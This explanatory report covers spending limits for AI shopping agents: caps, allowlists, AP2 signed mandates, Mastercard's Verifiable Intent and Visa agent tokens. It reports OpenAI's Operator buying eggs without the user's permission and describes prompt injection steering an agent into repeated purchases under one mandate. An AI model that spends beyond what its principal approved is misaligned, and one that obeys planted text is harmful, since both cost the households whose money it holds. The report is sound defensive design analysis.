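# Spending Limits for AI Agents: Mandates, Caps and Allowlists as Partial Delegation

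## What it means to let an AI agent spend within limits

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out tasks by operating other software. Some agents now spend money to order groceries, book travel or buy data from other programs. A spending limit is a rule set in advance by the principal, the person or organisation whose money the agent spends. It restricts how much the agent may pay, whom it may pay, or how long it may keep paying, and the agent can make any payment the rule allows without asking the principal first.

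A household might have an agent reorder its groceries and supplies from a supermarket, a pharmacy and a pet-food seller. The agent may pay up to $100 at a time and up to $1,000 a month. Retailers would like this kind of business. In the transcript of a Walmart conference talk, *Morgan Stanley TMT Conference 2026* (2026), the company's speaker calls such shopping "chores" and wants AI to put it "on autopilot".

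### Approving everything, approving nothing, and the course between

Under per-purchase approval, as in ChatGPT Wallet, the agent fills the basket and a person confirms each payment. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*, the user sees the merchant, items, total and chosen card before confirming, for example with a face or fingerprint scan. If the household orders twelve times a month, someone has to look at twelve baskets, and an order waits whenever nobody is near a phone.

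With unrestricted access, the household gives the agent a card number or account login, and the agent can pay anyone any sum up to the balance or credit limit. Nobody confirms the payments, and the household discovers mistakes on its statement.

Spending within limits lies between these. The household grants a standing mandate, which is permission given once for every later payment that meets its conditions. Twelve orders of about $70 at the three shops go through unattended. An order for $140 fails or goes to a person. Hindustan Times reports that the first release of OpenAI's wallet has no rules on spending limits, product categories or time periods, but that OpenAI intends to add them later.

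This is delegation because the agent makes real decisions, such as what has run low, which brand to buy and when to pay. It is partial because the household still decides how much the agent can spend, at which shops and for how long, and can change those limits. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) starts from principal-agent theory, the part of economics that studies one party acting for another. In that theory, people delegate when acting for themselves is costly or when they lack information. Gong's goal for agents that make payments is "bounded autonomy", meaning as much economic action as a principal can safely delegate, rather than as much machine discretion as possible.

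*Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for checking who may commit an organisation to what, gives a company example. An agent at a fictional firm may pay approved vendors within limits of $5,000 and $25,000, but never gets unrestricted access to the firm's bank account. It pays a routine $3,800 invoice by itself. When it proposes paying $50,000 to a new vendor, it needs approval from the manager who delegated to it. Her approval covers only that transaction, and the same two limits apply to the agent's next proposal. In the household example, approving one $140 order should likewise leave the cap at $100, since raising the cap would be a different and more lasting decision.

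### What each kind of limit stops

The household's mandate has a cap on each payment, a cap on the monthly total and an allowlist of shops. The remaining rows of the table list limits the household might add.

| Limit | In the household | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on one payment | $100 | A single large purchase, such as a $900 coffee machine | Many small payments, or one large purchase in nine instalments |
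| Cap on the total (a budget) | $1,000 a month | Losses above $1,000 in a month | Everything about how the agent spends the $1,000 |
| Velocity limit by count | Four payments a week | A burst of payments, as when an agent keeps retrying an order | A few large mistakes |
| Allowlist of payees | Three shops | Payment to an unknown seller | Anything the three shops stock, gift cards included |
| Allowlist of categories | Groceries and supplies | Payment to, say, a casino or an airline | The wrong goods in the right category; televisions, if the check sees only that the seller is a supermarket |
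| Expiry | Six months | Use of a permission that everyone has forgotten | All spending before the date |
| Approval above a threshold | Ask above $60 | Unattended purchases of any size that worries the household | Everything below $60, and approvals that people give without reading |

Most of these limits are weak alone. A $100 cap with no budget lets the agent pay $100 any number of times, and a $1,000 budget with no allowlist can all go to one fraudulent seller in an afternoon. Together, the household's three limits set its exposure (the most the agent could wrongly spend without breaking any of them) at ten $100 payments a month, all to shops the household knows. Strictly, a budget that refills each month is also a velocity limit, on the amount spent instead of the number of payments. The refill is convenient, but it also renews the exposure. Without an expiry date, the exposure over a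 year is $12,000, though a household that reads its statements would presumably step in sooner.

A spending limit must also specify what happens when it is reached. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway that meters what a company's staff spend on AI models. Each rule sets a scope, a threshold, a time window and the action the gateway takes when a user's spending crosses the threshold. One sample rule emails the user at 90% of a monthly allowance and blocks further use at 100%. A separate setting determines whether a rule may block at all, so one rule may refuse a payment while another with the same dollar limit only reports it. The gateway's designers turn on every new rule by default because a cap that someone forgot to enable does nothing and gives no sign of it.

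Approval above a threshold seems to be the limit that best matches what people say they want. Talk Business & Politics reports a consumer survey in which 67% of respondents would require human review of an agent's transaction over a certain amount, though most of them had probably never used such an agent. The consultancy Thoughtworks would also require extra checks for a new supplier, a long contract or an unusual change in buying pattern, and would send irreversible actions to a person regardless of value.

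### Where a limit takes effect

The words "no more than $100 a payment" can sit in at least five places, and their force depends heavily on which.

The easiest place to set a spending limit is in the agent's own instructions. The household types the rule into the chat and trusts the model to follow it. In 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". Operator ordered the eggs without permission for $31, according to his column in the AI Incident Database. OpenAI replied that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards and "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", the NZ Herald reported. The company promised to get better at detecting when the model should ask the user, which suggests that asking depended at least partly on the model's judgement.

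A limit can instead sit in the application, the ordinary software around the model. Payment requests pass through this software, which can check the whole basket against the household's rules. The agent can bypass this check if it also has a login to a shop that stores a card, and Operator had needed Fowler's logins for grocery delivery services.

The payment credential is a third place to set limits. An agent token, a substitute card number for one agent, can carry restrictions that apply wherever the agent uses it. EMARKETER's *Walmart’s OnePay integrates with Google’s agentic protocol* describes Walmart's OnePay becoming a credential provider, the party that checks a payment mandate and releases a usable credential. OnePay will help Google's agents define spending limits, merchant parameters and reuse controls under AP2, an open protocol in which signed mandates contain the principal's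 conditions.

Banks and card networks can check the payment itself. Quartz (2026) reports that in the June 2026 arrangement between Visa and OpenAI, OpenAI lets the agent browse and buy while Visa handles authorisation and watches for fraud. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) adds that users would be able to set spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements.

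A British pilot is closer to the household's case. An agent belonging to the pizza chain Papa John's paid from a customer's bank account through a variable recurring payment, which Tech.eu's *Papa John’s pizza order first UK cardless payment by AI agent* (2026) explains as a permission for repeated payments of varying amounts. The customer sets up the mandate once and chooses limits per merchant or per period, according to The Paypers' *Papa John's, TrueLayer test AI-led Pay by Bank*. The bank checks each payment and declines any that exceeds these limits, and the customer can cancel the mandate from the banking app. The companies claim that no agent can override the cap. This is plausible because the bank runs the check and the agent never receives the customer's password, but one pizza order is a weak test. The customers also confirmed the order first, according to TechRadar's *Nine Papa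 John's pizzas, no credit card*, which calls a monthly budget with free choice "a much bigger step".

On a blockchain, program code can enforce spending limits in place of a bank. *SoK*, a survey of payments between agents (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), sorts designs by where the code holds the spending authority: in a contract between the agent and the functions it can call, in an allowance that the digital token itself enforces, or in a smart-contract wallet that checks each operation before executing it. Such a wallet can, for instance, accept a temporary session key for only a few listed actions.

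### Trusting the agent and checking the agent

A limit in the agent's instructions holds only if the model remembers the rule, adds up its past spending correctly and resists any text that a dishonest seller has planted on a web page. A limit in outside software holds if the software compares two numbers correctly. With a limit of 100, it rejects a payment that would bring spending to 140, whatever the agent believes. *Agent Contracts* (2026), a framework for bounding what agents consume, calls these soft and hard enforcement. In soft enforcement, prompts tell the agent how much of its budget remains and the agent regulates itself. In hard enforcement, an external monitor halts the agent if it exceeds the limit.

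*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026), an experiment on coding agents, found that once software enforced a cap on computing use, telling the agent its budget achieved no more than a content-free sentence did.

Hard enforcement also has gaps. *Agent Contracts* points out that a monitor tracking a language model's computing costs receives the price of a call only after the call returns, so a single call can exceed the limit. This is less of a problem with groceries, because a basket usually has a price before anyone pays. A harder problem is that outside software can check only the information it has access to. The household can write "don't buy what we already have" into the agent's instructions, but no bank can check it. Preferences therefore tend to be left to the agent, where enforcement is weakest, while outside checks cover numbers and names.

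### Inside the limits and still wrong

Fowler had not asked anyone to buy the eggs, but the purchase would have passed every limit in the household's mandate, assuming the delivery service was on its list. The eggs were groceries and cost less than $100. An approval step outside the agent's control would have caught the purchase.

PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* gives a more expensive example. A person who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000 has approved a budget. The agent can then choose the airline, accept a non-refundable fare, add insurance and split the trip across several charges, all without asking again. Zhang and colleagues call this a "gap between formal permission and substantive consent".

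An agent can stay within its budget and still misspend. Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, gave 12 models 80 tasks that required buying data from simulated sellers with small real payments. In one task with a budget of $0.024, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 had each made twelve purchases when a seller demanded a second payment for a document they had already bought. Sonnet paid again, spent $0.013 in total and failed the task. Opus refused, bought the document elsewhere for ten times the price, spent $0.022 in total and passed. Sonnet passed all 27 tasks in the budget group but only 7 of the 26 in which sellers tried to cheat.

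The results call for some caution because BlockRun, the company behind the benchmark, operates the gateway that carried the test, each model attempted each task once, and the sums ranged from fractions of a cent to a few cents. Still, the gap between the two skills is wide enough to take seriously. A cap high enough for ordinary household spending would not stop a duplicate $40 order at an approved shop. Chen and colleagues recommend comparing each request with past receipts and listed prices before payment, which might stop it. Software can therefore check some of what the principal would otherwise leave to the agent's judgement, but this requires writing more rules.

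It probably cannot move all the way. Thoughtworks observes that ten purchases, each permitted, may together leave a company dependent on one supplier, and that an agent may follow every encoded rule and still act against the organisation's interests. Zhang and colleagues seem to go too far when they write that authorisation policies do not capture cumulative spending, since their own classification includes policies with cumulative bounds, such as the household's limit of $1,000 a month. But such a bound tracks only the total spent, so it cannot detect dependence on a supplier or a cupboard full of unwanted coffee.

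The principal may well bear the cost of a permitted but unwanted purchase. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reports warnings from several large banks that customers may have to pay when an agent they authorised misunderstands them. An industry source told Fortune (2026) that liability for such purchases is "wide open right now". Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, finds that AP2 does not help once an agent has bought something its user did not approve.

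### Approval cost and widening

Whether letting an agent spend within limits is worthwhile depends on two things. The first is how much it reduces the time, attention and delay involved in confirming payments, setting limits and reviewing what happened. The household saves up to twelve confirmations a month, but it takes an afternoon to set up the limits, and someone has to read a statement and deal with the occasional refused order. The second is how well the limits resist widening, meaning any change that lets the agent spend more, more often, for longer or with more payees.

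A tight cap sends many orders back to a person for approval, and each interruption is a small reason to raise the cap. If a household raises its cap to $150, then $300, and adds shops to the allowlist whenever the agent requests them, the interruptions will stop, but the agent will have close to unrestricted access. Few interruptions could mean that the limits are well chosen or that they are very loose, so any count of approvals saved should also state the limits.

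Published specifications and product rules show what a limit can express, who must check it and who may change it, but not whether a particular bank or shop performs the check. Formal analysis takes the limits as given and works out the worst case, as in the household's $1,000, without estimating how probable it is. Experiments show what agents do under a cap and under pressure from sellers, but tests with simulated shops are poorly suited to studying how a family raises its limits as it grows comfortable. Incident records prove that a failure can happen but don't show how often, because nobody reports the purchases that go as ordered.

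Usage data are most relevant to the effort of approving payments, if they record how many payments went through unattended and how often people changed their settings. The companies that hold these data also sell the agents or the payment services, so it is worth asking what they chose to count. There is little evidence yet on whether limits widen over the years, because agents that pay are so new. Earlier spending limits on people, such as those on payment cards, have a longer record, but it applies to agents only as far as the same pressures do, above all the annoyance of a refused payment and the provider's interest in having more payments go through.

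## Protocol specifications: signed mandates in AP2 and Verifiable Intent

When a household's limits are kept outside its agent, the shop and the payment company need to know what the limits are and be sure that the household set them. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) handles this with mandates, which are digitally signed electronic records. The signer uses a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the record and whether anyone has altered it since. Google announced AP2 in September 2025, and its documentation was at version 0.2 in late August 2026.

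AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, the planting of text that redirects an agent, and it treats every language model in the chain as a potential attacker. The checks on a mandate must therefore run in deterministic code, which always gives the same output for the same input. AP2 covers only authorisation. A separate commerce protocol, such as Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, handles product catalogues, basket changes and the messages between shop and agent.

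### The five roles

The core text, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides a purchase among five roles. The shopping agent finds goods, fills the basket and places the order. The merchant supplies the checkout (the final basket with its prices) and verifies that the agent may buy those items. The credential provider releases a credential restricted to the purchase. The merchant payment processor collects the money for the merchant and verifies that the credential covers this checkout. The trusted surface is the screen where the household reads and approves its limits, and is the only role from which AP2 bars language models altogether. If a card network is involved, it checks the payment alongside the credential provider.

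One company may play several or all of the five roles. An AI company could run the shopping agent, show the household its limits and supply the household's card details. AP2 also lists a merchant that is also the credential provider, and Walmart's OnePay would come close to this when the household shops at Walmart. Each role's duties still apply, but a company's check on its own agent gives less assurance than a check by a separate bank.

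### Checkout and payment mandates, open and closed

AP2 splits the permission to buy into two records. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, the card network and the payment processor. The split means the card network doesn't need to see what a household bought at a pharmacy.

Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions, such as a maximum price and a list of shops, and a closed mandate authorises one finalised purchase at an exact price. The companies that check a purchase always receive closed mandates. If the household is present, it signs these itself after reviewing the basket, which is per-purchase approval. If it is away, the agent signs the closed mandates and attaches the household's open mandates, so the companies can check the purchase against the conditions.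 According to the AP2 specification, an ordinary web checkout can often replace the user-present procedure, so the open mandates are the protocol's main contribution.

Version 0.1 of AP2 had a Cart Mandate for purchases with the user present, an Intent Mandate for purchases in the user's absence, and a Payment Mandate to inform card networks that an agent was involved. However, the roadmap for that version included support only for user-present purchases and postponed user-absent and recurring payments to a later 1.x series. Version 0.2 already specifies user-absent purchases and defines a condition for repeated payments.

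Before the redesign, an Intent Mandate could include product categories, a preference for refundable goods and the agent's plain-language restatement of the request. Version 0.2 defines no condition for categories or refunds. This omission was probably sensible, since deterministic code cannot do much with a vague preference, but the household no longer has a ready-made way to specify "groceries and supplies". Anyone may define a further condition by giving it a unique name, a data format and a rule for evaluating it, but it will help only where the companies that check mandates have also adopted it.

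### A purchase while the user is away

In AP2's signed examples, the user wants the agent to buy a $199 pair of gold trainers without coming back for approval.

1. The user describes the task, and the agent drafts two open mandates. In the example, the checkout mandate names the shoe, a quantity of one and one shop. The payment mandate caps the price at $200 and names the same shop.
2. The trusted surface shows the drafts to the user, who approves them, for instance with a fingerprint. The surface then signs both. The payment mandate contains a hash of the checkout mandate, a short fingerprint computed from the record that would no longer match if anybody changed it.
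3. Both mandates also contain the agent's public key. Only the holder of the matching private key can close them, so a thief who copies the mandates cannot spend with them. The user now leaves.
4. The agent fills a basket. The merchant returns a signed checkout that states the items, the price and the shop.
5. The agent writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for this basket and signs them with its private key. Both contain a hash of the merchant's signed checkout, so nobody can attach the payment to a different basket unnoticed.
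6. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which checks the signatures, compares the payment with each condition and releases a payment token. It may first pass the mandates to the card network and obtain the token there.
7. The agent sends the token and the open and closed checkout mandates to the merchant. The merchant verifies that the basket is still the same and meets the conditions, then starts the payment.
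8. The payment processor verifies that the token belongs to this checkout, takes the payment and issues a signed receipt to the agent, the credential provider and the network. The merchant sends the agent a receipt for the checkout.

The agent drafts the limits in the first step. If the household asks for a $100 cap and the agent writes $1,000, the only safeguard is a person reading the screen before touching the fingerprint sensor. AP2 ensures that the screen shows the true contents, but it cannot make anyone read them carefully. Still, it is easier to ask people for one careful reading at the start than for twelve a month.

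The user's signature may also be made with a key that isn't the user's, because AP2 offers two models. Under the user-credential model, the trusted surface signs with the key belonging to a digital credential that an outside issuer has given the user. Under the trusted-agent-provider model, the company behind the agent obtains the user's consent on its own screen and signs with its own key, which AP2 requires it to keep out of the agent's reach. The shop and the bank then have only the company's assurance that the user agreed, and every shop has to decide which agent companies to trust.

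If a purchase fails any check, the receipt records an error. The checking software must treat any condition it does not recognise as failed, since otherwise an unfamiliar limit would have no effect. The merchant or the credential provider can then bring the user back to approve the finished basket. A merchant may also require confirmation when a request is too vague to fulfil with confidence. The number of approvals that an open mandate removes therefore depends partly on companies the household does not control, since the user will have to keep approving purchases at any shop whose software does not support the mandate's conditions.

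AP2 is less clear about how to refuse an order above the cap, the most ordinary case. One error code covers purchases that a company cannot match to the mandate's conditions, and it allows the decision to go back to the user. Another covers purchases that the mandate does not authorise, and it ends the attempt. A $140 order under a $100 cap seems to fit both, so one shop might ask the user while another drops the order.

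### The eight payment conditions

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight conditions. The table gives the rule for each and the setting closest to the household's limits of $100 a payment, $1,000 a month and three approved shops.

| Condition | When a payment passes | The household's setting |
|---|---|---|
| Amount range | It is in the stated currency, at or below the maximum, and at or above the minimum if there is one | Maximum of 10000, meaning $100 in cents |
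| Budget | This payment plus all earlier ones under the mandate comes to no more than the maximum; the checker then adds it to the running total | $1,000 |
| Agent recurrence | Enough time has passed since the previous use, and the number of uses is within the maximum if there is one | "On demand", with no fixed interval |
| Allowed payees | The payee is on the list | The supermarket, the pharmacy and the pet-food seller |
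| Allowed payment instruments | The card or account is on the list | One debit card |
| Allowed payment initiators | The firm that starts the payment for the user is on the list | None needed for a card |
| Reference to a checkout | The order's chain of mandates contains the open checkout mandate whose hash the payment mandate gives | The household's open checkout mandate |
| Execution date | The date of payment falls between the earliest and latest dates given | 1 to 30 November 2026 |

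The last row is there because of the monthly budget. An AP2 budget is a single total for the life of the mandate and never refills. A monthly recurrence doesn't solve this, because it allows only one payment a month and the household orders twelve times. The household could instead sign a new $1,000 mandate each month, which keeps the exposure at $1,000 and replaces twelve confirmations with one signature. It could also sign a six-month mandate with a $6,000 budget, but the agent could spend all of that in the first week, in sixty payments of $100.

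The household could perhaps sign six mandates in one sitting, each with a different month as its execution window. The specification doesn't appear to forbid this. However, a closed mandate may omit its execution date, which means immediate payment. The rule compares the window with the date field, so for the arrangement to work when that field is empty, every company would have to fill in today's date for itself.

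Other limits on the household's list are about as awkward to express. "Four payments a week" has no direct equivalent, because a weekly recurrence allows only one payment a week and the maximum number of uses covers the mandate's whole life. The household would need a new mandate every week with a maximum of four uses. "Ask above $60" is easier to approximate: the household can lower the payment cap to $60 and approve larger orders in person, if the shop responds to an order over the cap with the error that permits this.

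The lists of allowed payees and payment instruments cause fewer problems. AP2 protects the household's privacy by letting the agent hide entries irrelevant to a purchase, so the pet-food seller need not learn which pharmacy the household uses. In the signed examples, the agent can hide individual entries but not the cap. Hiding an entry can only shorten the list that the shop or bank sees, so it gives the agent no extra spending power.

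### Conditions on the goods

AP2's *Checkout Mandate* adds two conditions on the basket: a list of allowed merchants and a list of line items. Each entry in the item list gives acceptable product identifiers and a quantity, and the basket must satisfy every entry and contain nothing else. One example calls for a pair of shoes, red or blue, and a pair of socks. A basket with red shoes and socks passes, but red shoes alone fail, as do both pairs of shoes together.

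This works for a single errand whose goods the user can name in advance, but it suits the household badly because its baskets change with whatever has run out. AP2 also notes that the item rule does not support splitting one open mandate over several checkouts, and that any extension would need a way to prevent duplicate orders. The household's best option is to omit the item list and restrict only the shops, which leaves the agent free to buy anything the three shops sell.

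Even AP2's own examples can be hard to express with these conditions. In one, a user wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, near the main stage and for no more than $1,000. The amount range covers the price. "Near the main stage" can be checked only if somebody can list the acceptable tickets by identifier before the sale opens, or if the industry defines a new condition for seats. Otherwise it remains an instruction to the agent that can't be checked.

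A company other than the merchant checks the conditions on money before it releases a credential, but the merchant, who profits from the sale, checks the conditions on goods. The merchant's check will catch an agent that orders the wrong shoes by mistake, unless a dishonest merchant skips it. The signed records would help the user prove later that the merchant did so, although AP2 leaves the handling of disputes to others.

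### Where the wording leaves room

AP2 makes the expiry of a mandate optional. The core text only recommends the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish its task, and the signed examples last one hour. Elsewhere, the documentation describes mandates as long-lived and recommends that agents give users a way to manage active ones. An open payment mandate must refer to a checkout mandate and contain the agent's key, but it can be valid without a maximum amount, a total budget or an end date. AP2 therefore lets a household set tight limits but doesn't require any, so the defaults will come from whoever designs the agent's screens.

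Reuse of a mandate is a more serious gap. Suppose an agent has a mandate for one pair of shoes at up to $200, and prompt injection causes it to approve five separate checkouts at the approved shop. Each payment is within the cap and goes to an allowed payee. AP2 forbids the agent from presenting the mandate again until it has a receipt rejecting the earlier attempt, but this rule relies on the one participant that AP2 treats as likely to misbehave. Credential providers, networks and processors "may" reject overlapping mandates, which in a technical standard means they don't have to.

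The security chapter of AP2 even assigns the duty to the "non-deterministic portion" of the agent, which is the language model. That may be a drafting error, since the implementation notes suggest a better arrangement, in which deterministic code holds the agent's key and checks each closed mandate before signing. Developers who do this close most of the gap. A credential provider can close it without relying on the developer by keeping a record of the mandates it has already honoured, though this is harder when several companies each see only some of the payments.

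Read literally, the same rule also forbids the household's second grocery order, because the first order produces a receipt of acceptance and the agent may present the mandate again only after a rejection. Yet the recurrence condition exists so that an agent can use one payment mandate many times. The sensible reading is that recurrence is an exception, which is consistent with the documentation's description of receipts as "often" ending a mandate's use. But the documentation doesn't state the exception, so two developers could build incompatible software in good faith.

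AP2 is also inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum in an amount range as a whole number of cents, but the example below the definition gives 100.50, which would be about one dollar if read as cents. The signed example follows the definition and writes the $200 cap as 20000. The budget field has no stated unit. Its example of 1000.00 looks like dollars, but the payments that count against it are in cents. A developer who copies the wrong example could set a limit a hundred times too low, which somebody would notice when the first order was refused. The opposite error would turn a $100 cap into $10,000, and nothing would draw attention to it until the agent made a large purchase.

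The recurrence rule has smaller faults of the same kind. It requires payments to be "sufficiently separated in time" without defining a month as thirty days or a calendar month. It also allows a payment if the maximum number of uses is greater than or equal to the current number, so a mandate for twelve payments allows a thirteenth if the software counts only completed payments.

All of these problems were still in the documentation in late August 2026. It is a draft, and its maintainers could fix the units, the recurrence count and the missing exception with one sentence each. Fixing the reuse rule would also require a company to agree to keep count.

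### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard published a related specification, Verifiable Intent, on 5 March 2026. In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Fourez (2026) says that Mastercard developed it with Google and that it is aligned with AP2 but can be used with other protocols. Fourez is Mastercard's chief digital officer, so the article is an announcement rather than an assessment. Mastercard's technical summary, *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), labels the specification a draft, version 0.1.

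Verifiable Intent builds its proof in layers, and each layer names the key that must sign the next.

| Layer | Who signs it | What it contains | Stated lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | The credential provider | The user's email address, the last four digits of the card, the card scheme and the public key of the user's device | About a year |
| Layer 2, immediate mode | The user's device | The final basket and payment | About 15 minutes |
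| Layer 2, autonomous mode | The user's device | Conditions on the basket and payment, and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| Layer 3, autonomous mode only | The agent | The final payment, for the card network, and the final basket, for the merchant | About five minutes |

In immediate mode, the user confirms the exact purchase and the agent only forwards it. Mastercard's example is an order for three tennis balls at $5.99. In autonomous mode, the user sets boundaries and may then leave, as in a request for a racket and some balls under $300 from one named shop. The second layer in autonomous mode serves the same purpose as AP2's open mandates, and the two halves of the third layer correspond to AP2's closed payment and checkout mandates. The first layer resembles AP2's user-credential model and ties the permission to a particular card and device, so a merchant does not have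 to rely on an AI company's claim that the user agreed.

AP2 only recommends a short life for an open mandate, whereas a Verifiable Intent permission for autonomous buying lasts at most 30 days, if implementers keep to the stated range. A permission the household forgot about would then lapse within a month. Under Verifiable Intent, the household would sign about six times in half a year instead of confirming 72 orders, and a $1,000 total for each permission would be close to its monthly budget. A FIDO Alliance summary describes a biometric step that the user must complete before an agent can finish a purchase. In autonomous mode, the user completes this step when signing the conditions, so the purchase may follow weeks later.

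Sources differ on the number of condition types. Mastercard's summary mentions five when describing a sample program. An individual draft by outside developers, hosted by the IETF, lists seven: allowed merchants and line items for the basket, and allowed payees, amount ranges, budgets, recurrence and a reference between mandates for the payment. AP2 has similar conditions, plus ones for payment instruments, payment initiators and execution dates. The sample program may cover only part of the set, or the set may have grown. One independent implementation, in the agent software Revka, records every amount in whole cents to avoid the kind of confusion that AP2's examples can cause.

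Mastercard's announcement promises more than the conditions can enforce. Fourez asks how people can know that an agent did exactly what they requested "and nothing more", and gives buying an item in the right size as an example. According to the technical summary, software verifies the amount, payee and merchant when the agent buys, but the product's name, brand, colour and size are only informational. A user can enforce a size indirectly by listing the identifier of a specific product in that size. A user who only describes the product in words gets a trustworthy record that would help in a dispute, but no software will stop the wrong size from shipping.

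Borthwick and Msebenzi (2026), in *Verifiable Intent — environment.\* Constraint Family*, observe that the existing conditions describe the transaction but not the circumstances around it, such as whether the venue where it takes place is open. They suggest a new group of conditions for this. Their proposal is an independent submission, not a standard, but it shows how the list of conditions can grow. Each addition would let a principal delegate more precisely, but it would also give shops and banks another rule to support. A shop that did not yet support the rule would presumably send the customer back to approve the order by hand.

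### The FIDO Alliance and the state of live use

On 28 April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind passkeys, announced that it would develop standards for how agents authenticate themselves and pay, with AP2 and Verifiable Intent as initial contributions. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) reported that Google donated the whole AP2 protocol.

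Two groups are doing the work. According to the FIDO Alliance, members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair the authentication group, with co-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta. Members from Visa and Mastercard chair the payments group. It helps to have the two largest rival card networks working together, since a household's mandate is of little use if it works with only one brand of card. Shops and consumers are less well represented among the chairs, although they bear much of the cost when an agent buys the wrong thing.

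AP2 and Verifiable Intent, both contributed to the FIDO Alliance, are still drafts in 2026. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes them as a foundation that the payments group will evaluate and develop further, so the conditions, field names and lifetimes may all change. Four months after the announcement, AP2's documentation was still at version 0.2 and described work on the core specification as continuing within FIDO.

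Live use appears to be further behind. AP2's sample programs imitate payment providers, so a developer can watch mandates pass between agents without moving any money. AP2's documentation places truly delegated purchases "in the near future". It directs merchants who want to sell inside Google's AI products today to the Universal Commerce Protocol, with AP2 as an addition for purchases made in the user's absence. OnePay's role as a credential provider was also still a plan when the press reported it. Mastercard intended to build Verifiable Intent into Agent Pay, its service for purchases by agents, within months of March 2026. Several payment companies praised the idea in the announcement, but their praise does not show that they were processing payments with it. Neither AP2's documentation nor Mastercard's technical summary reports a purchase in which a customer's agent spent real money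 under an open mandate.

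## Card controls: agent tokens, virtual cards, merchant lists and velocity limits

Spending limits are easier to enforce on card payments than through signed mandates, because a bank already approves or declines each card payment. When a shop charges a card, its payment company sends a request to authorise the amount, called an authorisation request, through a card network such as Visa or Mastercard. The request goes to the issuer, the bank or financial company that provides the card. A limit on anything in that request, such as the amount or the seller, can work at any shop that takes cards, including shops that don't support AP2.

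### One payment from enrolment to settlement

Visa Intelligent Commerce, Visa's programme for purchases by agents, adds several steps before the authorisation request. The sequence below shows the household's agent buying $70 of groceries. It draws on Visa's developer guide, *Intelligent Commerce* (2025), and its published enrolment rules for agent companies.

1. The household adds its card to the agent's app. Visa issues an agent token in place of the card number, and the agent's company stores a reference to the token. The issuer may first check that the card is the household's, for example with a code by text message or a prompt in its banking app.
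2. The household creates a passkey, a cryptographic key that stays on its phone and works only after a fingerprint or similar check. If this step fails, the agent's company cannot set up purchases for the household unless Visa has approved an exception.
3. The household describes what it wants and confirms with the passkey. The agent's company sends Visa an instruction with a maximum amount, an expiry time and a description of the purchase.
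4. The agent fills a basket and asks Visa for a credential, giving the shop and the exact total. Visa compares this request with the instruction. If the two match, it releases the token with a security code for the transaction.
5. The agent enters the token at the shop's checkout, much as a person would type in a card number, or sends it through a software connection.
6. The shop's payment company sends the authorisation request. Visa compares it with the agent's earlier request for the credential. The issuer checks the funds in the account, its own fraud rules and any limits on the card.
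7. The shop collects its money, which is settlement. The agent's company reports the outcome to Visa, and the report helps if anyone later disputes the purchase.

The comparison in step 4 stops an agent from spending $140 under a $100 instruction, and the one in step 6 stops a shop from charging $700 for a $70 basket. The table shows where each of the household's possible limits would take effect.

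| Limit | When it takes effect | Who has to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent may use the card | When the agent asks for the credential | Visa, which registers agents and checks their signatures |
| Maximum amount | When the agent asks for the credential, and again at authorisation | Visa |
| Expiry of the instruction | When the agent asks for the credential | Visa |
| Seller | At authorisation | Visa, if it can match the seller's identifiers, or the issuer |
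| Monthly total | At authorisation, or earlier in the agent's software | The issuer or the agent's company |
| Number of payments in a period | At authorisation, or earlier in the agent's software | The issuer or the agent's company |
| Choice of goods | Before the agent asks for the credential | The agent's company |

Matching the seller is harder than matching the amount. The agent's company identifies a shop by name, country and web address, but the authorisation request contains identifiers from the shop's bank. On its product page, Visa treats a mechanism for linking the two as a requirement but does not describe one. Until such a link works reliably, Visa would have to either decline some legitimate orders or let some mismatched ones through.

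### How far Visa's instruction covers a household's limits

Visa's guide requires a maximum amount and an expiry time, while AP2 allows an open payment mandate with neither. An agent company using Visa's system therefore can't leave the household with a permission that has no ceiling or end date, although it could suggest a very high ceiling. The guide's sample instruction has a threshold of $10,000.

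The household's other limits fit the instruction less well. It has an optional field for one "preferred" merchant, and CyberSource, a Visa payment company, also describes this field as a preference, which is weaker than an allowlist. An instruction can contain several mandates, so the household could perhaps have one for each shop. The guide lists no field for a running monthly total or a maximum number of payments, though it has one for how often a purchase recurs. "Groceries and supplies" would go into the description as plain text.

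In the sample instruction, the customer's request reads "Authorize payment to Best Buy", but the preferred-merchant field is empty. These are only placeholder values, but a real developer could make the same mistake and submit a request that names a shop without restricting the payment to that shop in any of the checked fields.

Visa's documents also leave several steps to the user. In the guide's workflow, the customer authenticates the request, the agent lists some options, and the customer picks a product and a card. Only then can the agent retrieve the credential. Juspay, a payments company that connects agents to Visa, puts authentication later. Its software creates the instruction only after the user has chosen a product and confirmed with the passkey. In *Agentic Credentials for Purchases*, a guide from Basis Theory, which stores card details for other businesses, the customer's last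 step is also to approve a purchase.

The documented steps amount to per-purchase approval with a limit attached. They save the household from typing card details into each shop's website, but it would still have to approve each of its twelve monthly orders. Visa seems to intend unattended purchases too, because one of its sample requests asks the agent to find and buy a whole list of school supplies for under $100, and the recurrence field would make little sense if the customer had to choose every time. An agent company would have to build that unattended version on top of the documented steps.

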